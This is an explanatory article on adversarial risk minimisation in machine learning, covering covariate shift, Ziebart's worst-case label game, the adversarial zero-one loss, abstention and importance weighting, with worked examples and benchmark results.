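# Adversarial risk minimisation: training and testing learned models against the worst case

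## Learning from past data, and what goes wrong when conditions change

Adversarial risk minimisation is a family of machine-learning methods that choose a predictive model by its performance under the worst test conditions within stated limits, rather than by its average performance on past data. Researchers use these methods when a model may be used in conditions that its training examples did not represent, such as an unlit road, a new hospital's patients or spam with new wording. They change one part of an older, simpler procedure, which this section describes first.

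### Learning by average error

Inductive learning means drawing a general rule from particular examples. *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) divides the problem into three parts. A generator draws inputs x independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. A supervisor returns an output y for each x, according to a conditional distribution that is also fixed and unknown. A learning machine can compute any function in a given set, and training picks one of them. In an image task, x is a photograph, y is a label such as "pedestrian", and the set contains the functions a neural network can compute under different settings of its parameters θ.

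Picking a function requires a loss, a number that expresses how bad a prediction is. Zero-one loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so its average is the error rate. Log loss applies to models that output probabilities, and equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. It penalises confident mistakes heavily, since a model that gave the true label a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, while one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6.

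The quantity that a user cares about is the expected risk, the average loss over the whole distribution P from which cases come:

R(θ) = E_P[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)]

Here f(x; θ) is the model's prediction and ℓ is the loss. We cannot compute R(θ) because P is unknown. Vapnik instead uses the average loss on the n training examples, called the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the θ with the lowest empirical risk. Least squares and maximum likelihood, two of the oldest methods in statistics, are instances of ERM.

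ERM has a good justification. If the set of available functions is not too rich for the number of examples, then with high probability the training error is close to the expected risk for every function in the set at once, including the one that training picks. For two-class problems, Vapnik gives an explicit bound: the true error rate is below the training error plus a term that shrinks as examples accumulate and grows with the richness of the set. The bound holds for any P, provided future cases come from the same P as the training examples. Vapnik's own test case was digit recognition, with 9,709 training digits and 2,007 test digits from one US postal database. A network trained by ERM had an error rate of 5.1%, which is a fair forecast for more American mail of the same kind but not for another country's handwriting.

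Statisticians call this the IID assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) observe in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that anyone who relies on ERM implicitly makes this assumption, and that biased sampling or a changing environment can easily break it.

### A detector trained by day and used at night

*How AI Handles Uncertainty* (Davey, 2018), an interview with the computer scientist Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago, gives the example of a self-driving car whose object detector was trained on clean, well-lit images. The detector might recognise objects 80% of the time by day but 40% on a rainy night.

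Those figures are illustrative, but Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, measured a similar effect. Xu trained one type of detector on five sets of 40,000 road images and tested every version on night images only. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Training on day images alone gave 31.8. Replacing 5,000 of the day images with night images raised the score to 41.9, and an even split gave 45.5. Most of the improvement came from the first 5,000 night images. Xu used a single random seed, so the small differences among the mixed sets may be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of ten points.

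Darkness alone does not necessarily make a model perform worse. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring distribution shifts, a model trained on roughly equal numbers of daytime and non-daytime images scored slightly higher on non-daytime images alone than on a mixture. The images came from the same driving collection that Xu used. The comparison is loose, because this model only had to report which kinds of object were present, and other researchers had found worse results on non-daytime images when a model must also locate the objects.

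Training error does not reveal any of this. If all 40,000 training images show daylight, a model's behaviour on night images contributes nothing to its empirical risk. Two models that agree on every day image and disagree on every night image get identical scores, so ERM gives no reason to prefer either. Including a few night images provides limited help, because the average can hide a high error rate on them. Suppose model A errs on 5% of day images and 60% of night images. If one image in twenty is taken at night, its overall error rate is only 7.75%, but a taxi firm that works only after dark would see an error rate of 60%. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make a stronger, general point in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a model with low expected risk may still perform arbitrarily badly on any given input, which matters wherever a single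 catastrophic failure is unacceptable.

A wrong answer would do less harm if it came with a low stated probability, because the system could then act cautiously, as a human driver slows down for an unknown object in the road. But that probability is often high, as a small example shows. Suppose a classifier has one input x and uses logistic regression, which computes the probability of "pedestrian" as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). Suppose also that all training inputs lay between −1 and 1, and that training settled on θ = 2. At x = 1 the formula gives 88%. At x = 5, far outside the training data, it gives 99.995%. The formula has no term for how many training examples lay near x, so the stated probability keeps rising as x moves away from the boundary between the classes. Neural networks usually end in a formula of the same family and can fail in the same way. In Davey's interview, Ziebart describes the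 result as "strong predictions that are just inaccurate".

### Covariate shift

If the future may differ from the past in any way at all, then, as Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, note, no one can learn anything from the past. Something has to stay fixed. Call the distribution that produced the training data the source, S, and the one on which the model will be used the target, T. Covariate shift is the assumption that inputs are distributed differently in the two, while the chance of each label given the input stays the same:

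P_S(x) ≠ P_T(x), but P_S(y | x) = P_T(y | x)

Xu treats the move from day to night as a covariate shift. Night images have different pixels, but a given image has the same correct labels whichever collection it came from. In label shift, by contrast, some labels become more or less common, but the cases under each label look the same as before, as when an epidemic makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms. In concept shift, the correct label for a given input changes, as when a bank redefines which transactions count as fraud.

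Covariate shift can cause errors even though the right answer to every input is unchanged. It would be harmless with unlimited data about every possible input and a model flexible enough to fit all of it. Real models are limited, and ERM fits them most closely where the source data are dense. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, follows the curve closely there and misses it elsewhere. Where the source has no examples, the prediction depends on the form of the model and on accidents of training. Liu and Ziebart therefore warn that good performance on source data does not guarantee good performance on the target, even under this fairly mild kind of change.

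### Ziebart's project

Ziebart proposed to start from the worst case. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, supported his project, "Towards Safer Inductive Learning", through its 2015 grant programme. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, who had pledged $10 million after the institute's conference in Puerto Rico that January. The institute picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years (Future of Life Institute, *$11M AI safety research program launched*). Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the first round at $6.5 million and describes the programme as the first peer-reviewed one of its kind. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000. It listed robustness to changes of context and the calibration of uncertainty among promising research directions,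 "though with low confidence", and Ziebart's proposal addressed both. The recommended amount for his project was $134,247, a small share of the total (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Brian Ziebart*).

The proposal begins from the observation that "I don't know" is often a safe and appropriate answer. People become less certain as they move away from what they have experienced, but common statistical models tend to become more certain. Ziebart wanted to build the predictor around the worst future data that would still match past observations, rather than patch existing methods.

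Suppose a new input has two possible labels, past observations give no information about which is correct, and log loss measures the error. A model that gives one label 90% probability risks a loss of 2.3 if the other is correct, while one that gives each label 50% always loses 0.69, the lowest possible worst-case loss. Minimising the worst case therefore leads the model to express uncertainty here, without a separate mechanism for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Where past data largely determine the labels, the worst case is not much worse than the average, so the model can make confident predictions.

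Ziebart planned to develop this approach for covariate shift, with different penalties for different mistakes, so that missing a pedestrian could count for more than braking at a shadow. He also planned to analyse it mathematically and to test it on ordinary learning tasks and on active learning, in which an algorithm selects the examples that people should label. Kumar reports that by October 2016 the group had extended the covariate-shift method to predicting numerical quantities and had derived a new multi-class classifier from the same principle. In 2018, Davey found that the work was still confined to training settings. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, acknowledge that the method can leave too much uncertainty in its predictions for the target when the past data impose too few constraints, and they propose a richer set of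 constraints to fix this.

### The general form

Ziebart's question is one case of a general recipe. Let U be the uncertainty set, the set of test distributions Q from which an imagined adversary may choose. The learner then solves

min over θ of { max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)] }

The inner maximum is the adversarial risk of the model with parameters θ, which is its expected loss under the worst distribution the adversary can choose from U. The outer minimum selects the model with the lowest adversarial risk. If U contains only the distribution formed by the training examples, the adversary has no choice to make and the method reduces to ERM.

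Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand, and who plans for the worst distribution consistent with them. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed a harsher version that drops probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome in a set. Kuhn and colleagues think this version tends to be too cautious, because it treats every outcome in the set alike, however improbable.

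The degree of caution depends on U. The table compares the imaginary model A from earlier with a model B, which is worse by day but much better at night.

| | Error by day | Error at night | Average with 5% of cases at night | Worst case with at most 10% at night | Worst case over any mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 60% | 7.75% | 10.5% | 60% |
| Model B | 12% | 20% | 12.4% | 12.8% | 20% |

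ERM selects A, and so does a learner whose adversary may raise the share of night cases to 10%. If the adversary may raise that share above roughly 15%, the learner selects B. The right limit cannot be determined from the data behind the table, so someone has to make a judgement about the future before training starts.

### What the adversary controls

Most of the literature uses one of three kinds of uncertainty set, which differ in what the adversary may alter. In the first, used by Liu and Ziebart, the adversary leaves the inputs unchanged and chooses how likely each label is for each input, provided that certain averages still agree with the training data. In the second, the adversary makes some kinds of case more common and others rarer. The night-time table is an example, and Hu and colleagues study a general version in which the adversary multiplies the loss on each training example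 by a weight. In the third, the adversary may shift each input by up to a fixed distance ε, for instance by changing the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice.

Usually no such adversary exists. Kuhn and colleagues call the opponent "nature", but nothing in nature is trying to make a car's detector fail. Imagining an opponent is a cautious way to work out how bad things could get when no one can say how likely each possibility is. Sometimes the attacker is real, as when someone disguises malicious software to get it past a filter. This difference affects the choice of U. When the opponent is imaginary, U should cover the changes that may plausibly occur, and a needlessly large set reduces accuracy without any benefit. A real attacker, however, looks for whatever the designer left out of U.

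### One name, several quantities

Authors define "adversarial risk" differently. Hu and colleagues define it as the expected loss after the worst reweighting of cases. Uesato and colleagues define it as the average, over cases, of the highest loss within distance ε of each input. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) defines it as the probability that a prediction fails somewhere in a region around the case, and that region may cover the label as well as the input. Pydi and Jog write in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) that no definition is universally accepted. They also prove that some versions for small input changes are equal under certain mathematical conditions.

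Authors disagree about what counts as a success for the adversary, even for the same set of permitted changes. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three criteria, which differ in a simple example. Suppose a number x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, its true label is "positive" when x is above zero, and the adversary can move x by up to 0.1.

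| The adversary succeeds if the prediction on the altered input differs from | Risk of a perfect classifier | Risk of a classifier that always answers "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| the prediction on the original input | 10% | 0% |
| the true label of the original input | 10% | 50% |
| the true label of the altered input | 0% | 55% |

The useless classifier is flawless by the first criterion, while the perfect one is not. The three criteria coincide when the classifier was right on the original input and no permitted change alters the true label. That is a reasonable assumption for invisible changes to a clear photograph, but it does not hold in general. Diochnos and colleagues found that the criteria gave significantly different bounds even for a simple rule-learning problem.

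The abbreviation ARM causes the same confusion. In Kumar's account of the Chicago project, it refers to work in which the adversary chooses labels. Hu and colleagues use it for work in which the adversary reweights whole cases. Their theorems about ARM, some of which are discouraging, do not apply to the label-choosing version.

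## Training against the worst labels the data allow

Ziebart's group gave the adversary control of the labels. Most inputs appear in a training set only once, with one label, and that label is partly a matter of chance. Of two nearly identical blurred photographs, one may show a pedestrian and the other a post. One label is not enough to estimate how likely "pedestrian" is for such a photograph, but averages over thousands of examples are fairly reliable. The label game therefore takes certain averages as given and lets the adversary decide everything else about the labels.

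### The rules of the game

Fathony, Asif and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification*, set out the game for any classification task and any table of costs for mistakes. It starts from a feature function φ(x, y), which turns an input and a label into a list of numbers. The modeller averages each number over the training examples. The predictor then picks, for every training input x, the probability p(ŷ | x) with which it will announce each label ŷ. The adversary replies with its own probabilities q(y | x) for the true label. It tries to make the expected loss as high as possible, but it has to reproduce the training averages of φ:

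min over p { max over q of E[loss(ŷ, y)] }, subject to E_q[φ(x, y)] = the training average of φ(x, y)

In both expectations the inputs come from the training set, so the adversary cannot alter them.

Suppose a spam filter learns from 100 emails, half of which contain the word "prize". People marked 45 of the 50 prize emails as spam, and 10 of the other 50. If the only feature records whether an email is spam, the adversary must keep the overall share of spam at 55% but may choose which emails are spam. The words in the emails then don't help the predictor, and its best strategy is to call every email spam, with an error rate of 45%. A second feature could equal 1 when an email is spam and also contains "prize". The adversary would then have to make an average of 45 of the 50 prize emails spam. The predictor could call the prize emails spam and the others legitimate, and its error rate would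 be 15% whatever the adversary did.

The predictor may use any rule, however complicated. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016), a parallel derivation of much of the same theory, contrasts ERM, which judges a limited class of functions on the training data alone, with the minimax learner, which considers every function but judges each on a set of distributions around the training data.

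### Maximum entropy as a cautious strategy

The idea comes from an older problem in statistics. Suppose customers rate a shop as −1, 0 or 1, and a forecaster who knows only that the average rating is 0.25 must state a probability for each rating. Many distributions have this average. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y). Entropy is the expected log loss of a forecaster who knows P and states it, so it measures how hard the outcome is to predict. Here, the maximum-entropy distribution gives −1, 0 and 1 probabilities of 21.6%, 31.8% and 46.6%, and its entropy is 1.05.

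Scholars have long disputed why anyone should follow this advice. Flemming Topsøe offered a reason in 1979: the maximum-entropy forecast also has the lowest worst-case log loss. His reason attracted little attention before *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) revived and extended it.

In the shop example, each step up the scale multiplies the maximum-entropy forecast's probability by 1.47, so its log loss falls by 0.38 per step. Its expected loss therefore depends only on the average rating. Every distribution with an average of 0.25 gives an expected loss of 1.05, so the adversary cannot raise the loss by choosing among them. Any other forecast has an expected loss above 1.05 if the ratings follow the maximum-entropy distribution, so its worst case is higher.

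When there are inputs as well as labels, the same reasoning gives the predictor this strategy:

p(y | x) = exp(θ·φ(x, y)) / Σ_j exp(θ·φ(x, j))

This is logistic regression for any number of labels. Farnia and Tse credit Adam Berger and colleagues with proving in 1996 that it maximises entropy given the inputs. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (2020) places it among the "minimax risk classifiers", whose error bounds come later. Farnia and Tse also show that least squares is the minimax solution when the loss is the squared error, so two standard examples of ERM are also minimax strategies.

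Yet logistic regression is also the method that was so overconfident far from its training data in the earlier example. This can happen because the game scores predictions only at the training inputs. The adversary can exploit ambiguity there, but absurd predictions elsewhere don't affect the score. To get caution about unfamiliar inputs, Ziebart's group had to change the inputs at which the game scores predictions, as the next section describes.

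Grünwald and Dawid extended Topsøe's result to other losses. They define the entropy of a distribution as the lowest expected loss that a forecaster who knows the distribution can achieve. For zero-one loss, this is the error rate of someone who always guesses the most common outcome. In the shop example, the distribution that maximises this entropy gives the ratings −1, 0 and 1 probabilities of 1/6, 5/12 and 5/12. Under this distribution, guessing 0 and guessing 1 both have an error rate of 58.3%. But under other distributions with the same average, a forecaster who always guesses 1 can be wrong 75% of the time, and one who always guesses 0 can be wrong every time. The safe strategy is to guess 1 two-thirds of the time and 0 one-third of the time, which keeps the error rate at 58.3% for every permitted distribution.

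Grünwald and Dawid describe their stance on worst-case reasoning as neutral and do not present their theorem as a reason to adopt it. They warn that minimax methods are "not without problems of [their] own". One problem carried over from maximum entropy is a conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

### From a game to an ordinary minimisation

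Solving the label game directly would mean choosing a probability for every label of every training input at once, under constraints that link them all. Fathony and colleagues convert the game into a much easier problem in four steps.

The first step is to reverse the order of play, so that the adversary commits first and the predictor replies. This does not change the outcome, even though moving second is usually an advantage. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies because both players may randomise and the expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities.

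The next step is to replace the constraints with Lagrange multipliers, one for each feature, collected in a vector θ. On a training example with input x and label y, an adversary that chooses the label y′ receives the loss plus θ·(φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y)). θ is chosen to make the adversary's total as low as possible. If the adversary's average for some feature differs from the training average, increasing the size of that feature's multiplier, with the right sign, lowers the total without limit. The adversary therefore still has to match the averages.

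The third step reverses the order again, so that someone sets the prices first and the adversary replies. A minimax theorem by Maurice Sion permits this. Once the prices are fixed, no constraint connects one training example with another, so the fourth step splits the problem into a small separate game for each example. Write f_j = θ·φ(x, j) for the potential of label j, a score that the model gives to that label. The whole problem becomes

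min over θ of the average, over the training examples, of AL(f, y)

AL(f, y) = max over q { min over p of E[loss(ŷ, y′)] + Σ_j q_j f_j } − f_y

Fathony and colleagues call AL the adversarial surrogate loss. For any fixed q the expression is linear in θ, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so standard gradient methods reach the best θ.

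The game thus turns back into ERM, with a surrogate loss derived from the game instead of designed by hand. A modeller who uses ERM ordinarily starts by assuming a formula with parameters θ. Here the parameters θ are only the Lagrange multipliers on the constraints, and the form of the predictor follows from the features and the original loss.

### The zero-one version

With log loss, the procedure leads to logistic regression again. Zero-one loss gives a new method. It is the loss that most users of a classifier care about, but choosing the model with the fewest training mistakes is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently for large problems. In the label game the difficulty disappears, because the predictor may randomise. Fathony and colleagues found an explicit formula for the loss:

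AL(f, y) = max over non-empty sets S of labels { (Σ_{j in S} f_j + |S| − 1) / |S| } − f_y

Here |S| is the number of labels in S. The formula reflects the adversary's best strategy, which is to choose a set of labels S and give each the same probability. The predictor can then be right at most one time in |S|, so its lowest possible error rate is (|S| − 1)/|S|. The adversary also gains the average potential of the labels in S. Adding labels to S raises the error rate, but eventually the added labels have such low potentials that they reduce the average by more than the error rate rises.

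Take three labels with potentials 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5. If S contains only label 1, the value inside the brackets is 1.0. For labels 1 and 2 it is (1.6 + 1)/2 = 1.3, and for all three it is (1.1 + 2)/3 = 1.03. No other set does better than 1.3, so the adversary gives labels 1 and 2 a probability of 50% each. The predictor's best strategy is to announce label 1 with probability 0.7 and label 2 with probability 0.3. The resulting loss depends on which label is true:

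| True label | Adversarial surrogate loss | Chance that the predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

For the labels in S, the surrogate loss equals the predictor's chance of error. It exceeds that chance only for a label that the predictor has ruled out. The excess shows the learner which way to move, because the surrogate falls as soon as label 3's potential starts to rise, while a plain error count would stay at 1 after a slight rise.

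The best S always consists of the labels with the highest potentials, so a computer can find it without trying every set, by sorting the labels and adding them one at a time until the value stops rising. With two labels, the formula reduces to max{0, (1 − m)/2, −m}, where m is the true label's potential minus the other's. Farnia and Tse arrived at the same function and named the resulting classifier the maximum entropy machine.

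### The gap in multiclass support vector machines

The function resembles the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − m}, which support vector machines (SVMs) minimise. SVMs were among the most successful classifiers of the 1990s and 2000s. For two labels the hinge loss is Fisher consistent: with unlimited data and a rich enough model, minimising it gives the lowest possible error rate. Two extensions to three or more labels work well in practice but are not Fisher consistent. Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer's version penalises a model when the true label's score exceeds its strongest rival's by less than 1. Jason Weston and Chris Watkins's version adds up such penalties over all rivals.

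Crammer and Singer's version can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose that for some input, label 1 is correct 40% of the time and labels 2 and 3 are each correct 30% of the time. The best prediction is label 1. If all three potentials are equal, the expected loss is 1. Raising label 1's potential by a small amount t reduces the loss by t in 40% of cases and increases it by t in the other 60%, so the learner does best to leave the three labels tied. The expected adversarial loss, by contrast, falls from 0.67 when the labels are tied to 0.6 when label 1 leads by exactly 1, and rises again after that. At this minimum the learner predicts label 1, and the expected loss equals the lowest error rate that any predictor can have on this input.

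Fathony and colleagues proved that this holds for every table of losses in which the correct label has a smaller loss than any wrong one, as long as a single label is best. If several labels tie for best, some loss tables allow minimisers that choose badly. Intuitively, the result holds because, with unlimited data and sufficiently rich features, the adversary can match all the averages only by playing the true label probabilities, and the predictor's best reply to those probabilities is the best prediction.

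One earlier multiclass SVM, by Yoonkyung Lee, Yi Lin and Grace Wahba, is also Fisher consistent. But it penalises each wrong label's potential without comparing it with the true label's. Ürün Doğan and colleagues found in 2016 that this often makes it inaccurate when inputs have few features. SVM users therefore had to choose between a guarantee in the limit of unlimited data and good accuracy on modest datasets.

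To test whether the adversarial loss offers both, Fathony and colleagues compared the four methods on 12 public datasets with 3 to 15 classes and 106 to 6,435 examples. They split each dataset at random into training and test sets 20 times and averaged the results. They ran every method with the original features and again with a Gaussian kernel, which lets a linear method use a far richer set of features without computing them one by one.

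| Method | Fisher consistent | Average accuracy, original features | Average accuracy, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial zero-one loss | Yes | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| Crammer and Singer | No | 81.3% | 85.0% |
| Weston and Watkins | No | 81.0% | 84.8% |
| Lee, Lin and Wahba | Yes | 68.8% | 84.9% |

With the original features, the adversarial method was best, or statistically tied for best, on nine of the 12 datasets, while Lee, Lin and Wahba's method was best on none. On a 15-class dataset called libras, the two scored 74.1% and 34.0% respectively. The adversarial method therefore closed the gap, and Kumar reports that Ziebart's team saw this as substantial support for their whole approach. But it improved on Crammer and Singer's method by only a fraction of a percentage point, and with the Gaussian kernel all four methods performed about equally well. The team deliberately chose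 mostly datasets with few features, where the older consistent method was known to struggle. They also left out logistic regression, which is Fisher consistent for any number of labels and was already widely used.

Farnia and Tse's results for two labels are similarly mixed. Their classifier had a lower error rate than an SVM on five of six public datasets, for example 12% against 16% on a credit dataset. On the sixth, a set of chess endgames, its error rate was higher, at 7% against 3%.

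The method has a clearer advantage for losses that earlier methods had not handled well. When labels have an order, as in ratings from "poor" to "excellent", a prediction should be penalised more the further it is from the true rating. If the loss is the distance between the predicted and true ratings, the adversary can always achieve the worst case with at most two labels, with half the probability on each. Fathony and colleagues compared this version with two established SVM methods on eight datasets, using a Gaussian kernel. The average distance between the predicted and true labels was 0.53 for the adversarial method and 0.57 for each of the others.

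### Probabilities that are not forecasts

The zero-one version chooses its probabilities to avoid mistakes, and they need not match how often each label is correct, so users should be careful about reading them as confidence. In the example with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, the potentials that minimise the loss lead the predictor to choose label 1 with probability 100%. This choice gives the fewest mistakes on average, but label 1 is still wrong 60% of the time.

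In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) connected the zero-one and log-loss games through a family of losses that runs from zero-one loss to log loss as a single setting is adjusted. Under zero-one loss, the adversary gives equal probability to every label the predictor has not ruled out, while under log loss it uses the predictor's own probabilities. If the predictor gives two labels probabilities of 70% and 30%, the worst-case split is 50–50 under zero-one loss, 70–30 under log loss, and in between at intermediate settings. Training remains convex in the potentials.

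They trained deep neural networks with these losses on standard image collections. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, the zero-one version classified 89.3% of test images correctly, against 90.8% for log loss and 91.0% for an intermediate setting. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, differed much more, with an error of 73% for the zero-one version and below 6% for the other two. Since the zero-one network was right on nearly nine images in ten, an error that large probably means that the probabilities it gave its predictions were far too low.

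The zero-one version did better when the training labels were unreliable. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels corrupted at random, its accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 77.3% for log loss and 83.5% for the intermediate setting. It had no such advantage on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the zero-one version and log loss both scored about 42% at the same level of corruption and the intermediate setting scored 52.7%.

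### Letting the predictor decline to answer

The label game can also let the predictor abstain, in which case it incurs a fixed penalty α instead of risking a loss of 1. Fathony and colleagues solved this version for penalties up to 1/2. Their solution depends only on the lead of the highest potential over the second highest. If the lead is 1 or more, the predictor always predicts the label with the highest potential. If the lead is smaller, it predicts that label with a probability equal to the lead and otherwise abstains. For users who want a rule without randomness, Fathony and colleagues recommend predicting the label when the lead is at least 1/2.

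On the same 12 datasets, with a penalty of 1/2 and the original features, the fixed rule had an average loss of 0.186, compared with 0.207 and 0.246 for two SVM methods that can also abstain. The predictor abstained where the data were noisy rather than where there were many classes. It abstained on 58% of the red wine ratings but only 4% of the handwritten digits, although both datasets have ten classes.

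However, the option to abstain did not lower the overall loss. A classifier that always answers has an abstention loss equal to its error rate, and on these datasets the ordinary adversarial classifier averaged 0.184, against 0.186 for the abstaining one. With a Gaussian kernel, the figures were 0.149 and 0.175. Abstaining did replace some wrong answers with abstentions. On the wine data, the ordinary classifier was wrong in about 41% of cases, while the abstaining one gave a wrong answer in about 13% of all cases, or 30% of those it chose to answer. Whether that is better depends on what happens after the system abstains. A doctor can take over a difficult diagnosis, but a car that does not recognise an object still has to act. A penalty of 1/2 for abstaining is also high, since it makes abstaining worthwhile only when the best guess is more likely wrong than right.

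### Objects without a single correct outline

In some tasks, people can disagree about the correct training labels. An object detector learns from boxes that people have drawn around objects in photographs. If a man sits in a car with his legs hidden behind the door, one person may draw a box around the visible part of his body and another may include the legs. Ziebart expected that ten people would probably draw ten different boxes. A detector that treats one of them as the truth will learn to place boxes more precisely than the task defines them.

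Ziebart worked on this problem with Sima Behpour, also of the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kris Kitani of Carnegie Mellon University. According to Kumar, they added noise to the annotations during training so that the detector would learn to allow for ambiguity, and aimed for boxes that overlap those drawn by people by at least 70%. On an object-detection task from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the adversarial approach improved performance "by over 16%" compared with the best data augmentation method, which enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples. The figure comes without the underlying scores, and whether 16% is a large or modest improvement depends on how well the data augmentation method performed.

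### What the choice of features decides

In the spam example, adding one feature reduced the worst-case error rate from 45% to 15% on the same emails and labels, because it changed the list of averages that the adversary had to respect. Every result of the label game depends on this list, which people choose.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of features. Fathony and colleagues prove that the predictor's expected loss on the training inputs cannot exceed the value of the game, provided that the true label probabilities satisfy the constraints. Adding features lowers this bound but makes the condition harder to satisfy. Suppose the spam filter had a separate feature for each of the 100 emails. The adversary would have to reproduce all 100 labels exactly, so the worst-case error would be zero. The filter would have memorised its training set, and the guarantee would be worthless because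 it would assume that every email like the first one is certain to have the first one's label.

A partial remedy is to let the adversary miss each average by up to a small amount λ, since an average over a finite sample is uncertain. This adds a term to the minimisation equal to λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of θ. Statisticians had long used the same penalty, called the lasso, to stop models from fitting noise. Farnia and Tse's analysis gives it a new interpretation, in which a stronger penalty corresponds to an adversary with more freedom. The penalty also reduces the predictor's reliance on features of little value, because every nonzero entry of θ now adds to the quantity being minimised.

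Deep networks complicate this training because they learn their features. Bondugula and colleagues take the features φ from a network's second-to-last layer and train the whole network at once. The minimisation is convex in the final layer's weights, but not in the weights of the earlier layers. The constraints on the adversary depend on the features, so training the network also changes those constraints. If the learned features keep the adversary's labels close to the training labels, the worst-case error may be only slightly higher than the training error.

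## Predicting for a population unlike the training data

To make predictions in the label game cautious on unfamiliar inputs, Ziebart's group scored them on the target inputs, where people will use the model, instead of on the training inputs. They assumed covariate shift, meaning that only the distribution of inputs differs between the training data and the target. Most earlier work on covariate shift had used importance weighting, which reweights the training data to resemble the target.

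### Weighting the training examples

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by a density ratio with the target on top:

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x)

If night scenes make up 5% of the source and 50% of the target, each night image counts ten times and each day image about half. The weighted average loss over the source then equals the plain average over the target, because P_S cancels:

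E_S[w(x) ℓ(f(x; θ), y)] = E_T[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)]

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) credits Hidetoshi Shimodaira with establishing the method in 2000. With unlimited data, the method finds the model with the lowest target loss if every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source.

With limited data, a few examples can decide the result. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) gives an example in which source and target inputs follow bell curves centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 10 respectively. The weight is then 0.1 at the centre, 8.6 at x = 3 and 275 at x = 4. In a sample of 1,000 source examples, about 997 lie within 3 of the centre, and a single example at x = 4 would outweigh all of those combined. If that example had an unrepresentative label, the model would still learn to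 fit it. More data hardly helps, because the largest weight grows almost as fast as the sample.

Cortes and colleagues also ran an experiment with two-dimensional data. When the source's standard deviation was 0.3 times the target's, the error rate stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points. At 0.75 times, learning succeeded fairly quickly. Their error bound explains the difference. It requires the weights to have a finite second moment under the source:

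E_S[w(x)²] < ∞

For two bell curves with the same centre, this holds only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. Even then, the bound's error term shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/8) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about six times as many examples instead of four.

A common remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0, which gives ERM, and 1, which gives full weighting. A lower power makes the result more stable but corrects less of the shift. The best power depends on things the user usually doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is and how noisy the labels are. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) therefore averages models fitted with different powers instead of selecting one.

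### Measuring the loss on the target

Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, took a different route. In their game the predictor chooses p(y | x), the adversary chooses q(y | x), and the loss is log loss:

min over p { max over q of E_T[−ln p(y | x)] }, subject to E_S[φ(x, y)] = the source average of φ(x, y)

The adversary supplies the labels in both expectations, but the inputs come from the target in the first and from the source in the second. The adversary therefore has to reproduce the source observations, while its labels are scored on the target. The target is fixed, and is either known or estimated from unlabelled examples. The next section covers adversaries that choose the target population.

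The duality argument from the label game applies here too, so the best strategy is to maximise entropy, now averaged over the target inputs. A more confident prediction at x reduces this entropy in proportion to P_T(x), but helps to match the source averages in proportion to P_S(x). Confidence is therefore cheap where the source is dense and expensive where the target is dense. Balancing the two gives the robust bias-aware classifier:

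p(y | x) ∝ exp[(P_S(x) / P_T(x)) θ·φ(x, y)]

This ratio has the source on top, so it is the inverse of the importance weight. Suppose there are two labels and θ·φ favours "pedestrian" with log-odds of 2, meaning that the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the other label's is 2. The ratio multiplies the log-odds:

| Source density / target density | Log-odds after scaling | Probability of "pedestrian" | Importance weight at the same input |
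|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | none, as the source has no examples there |

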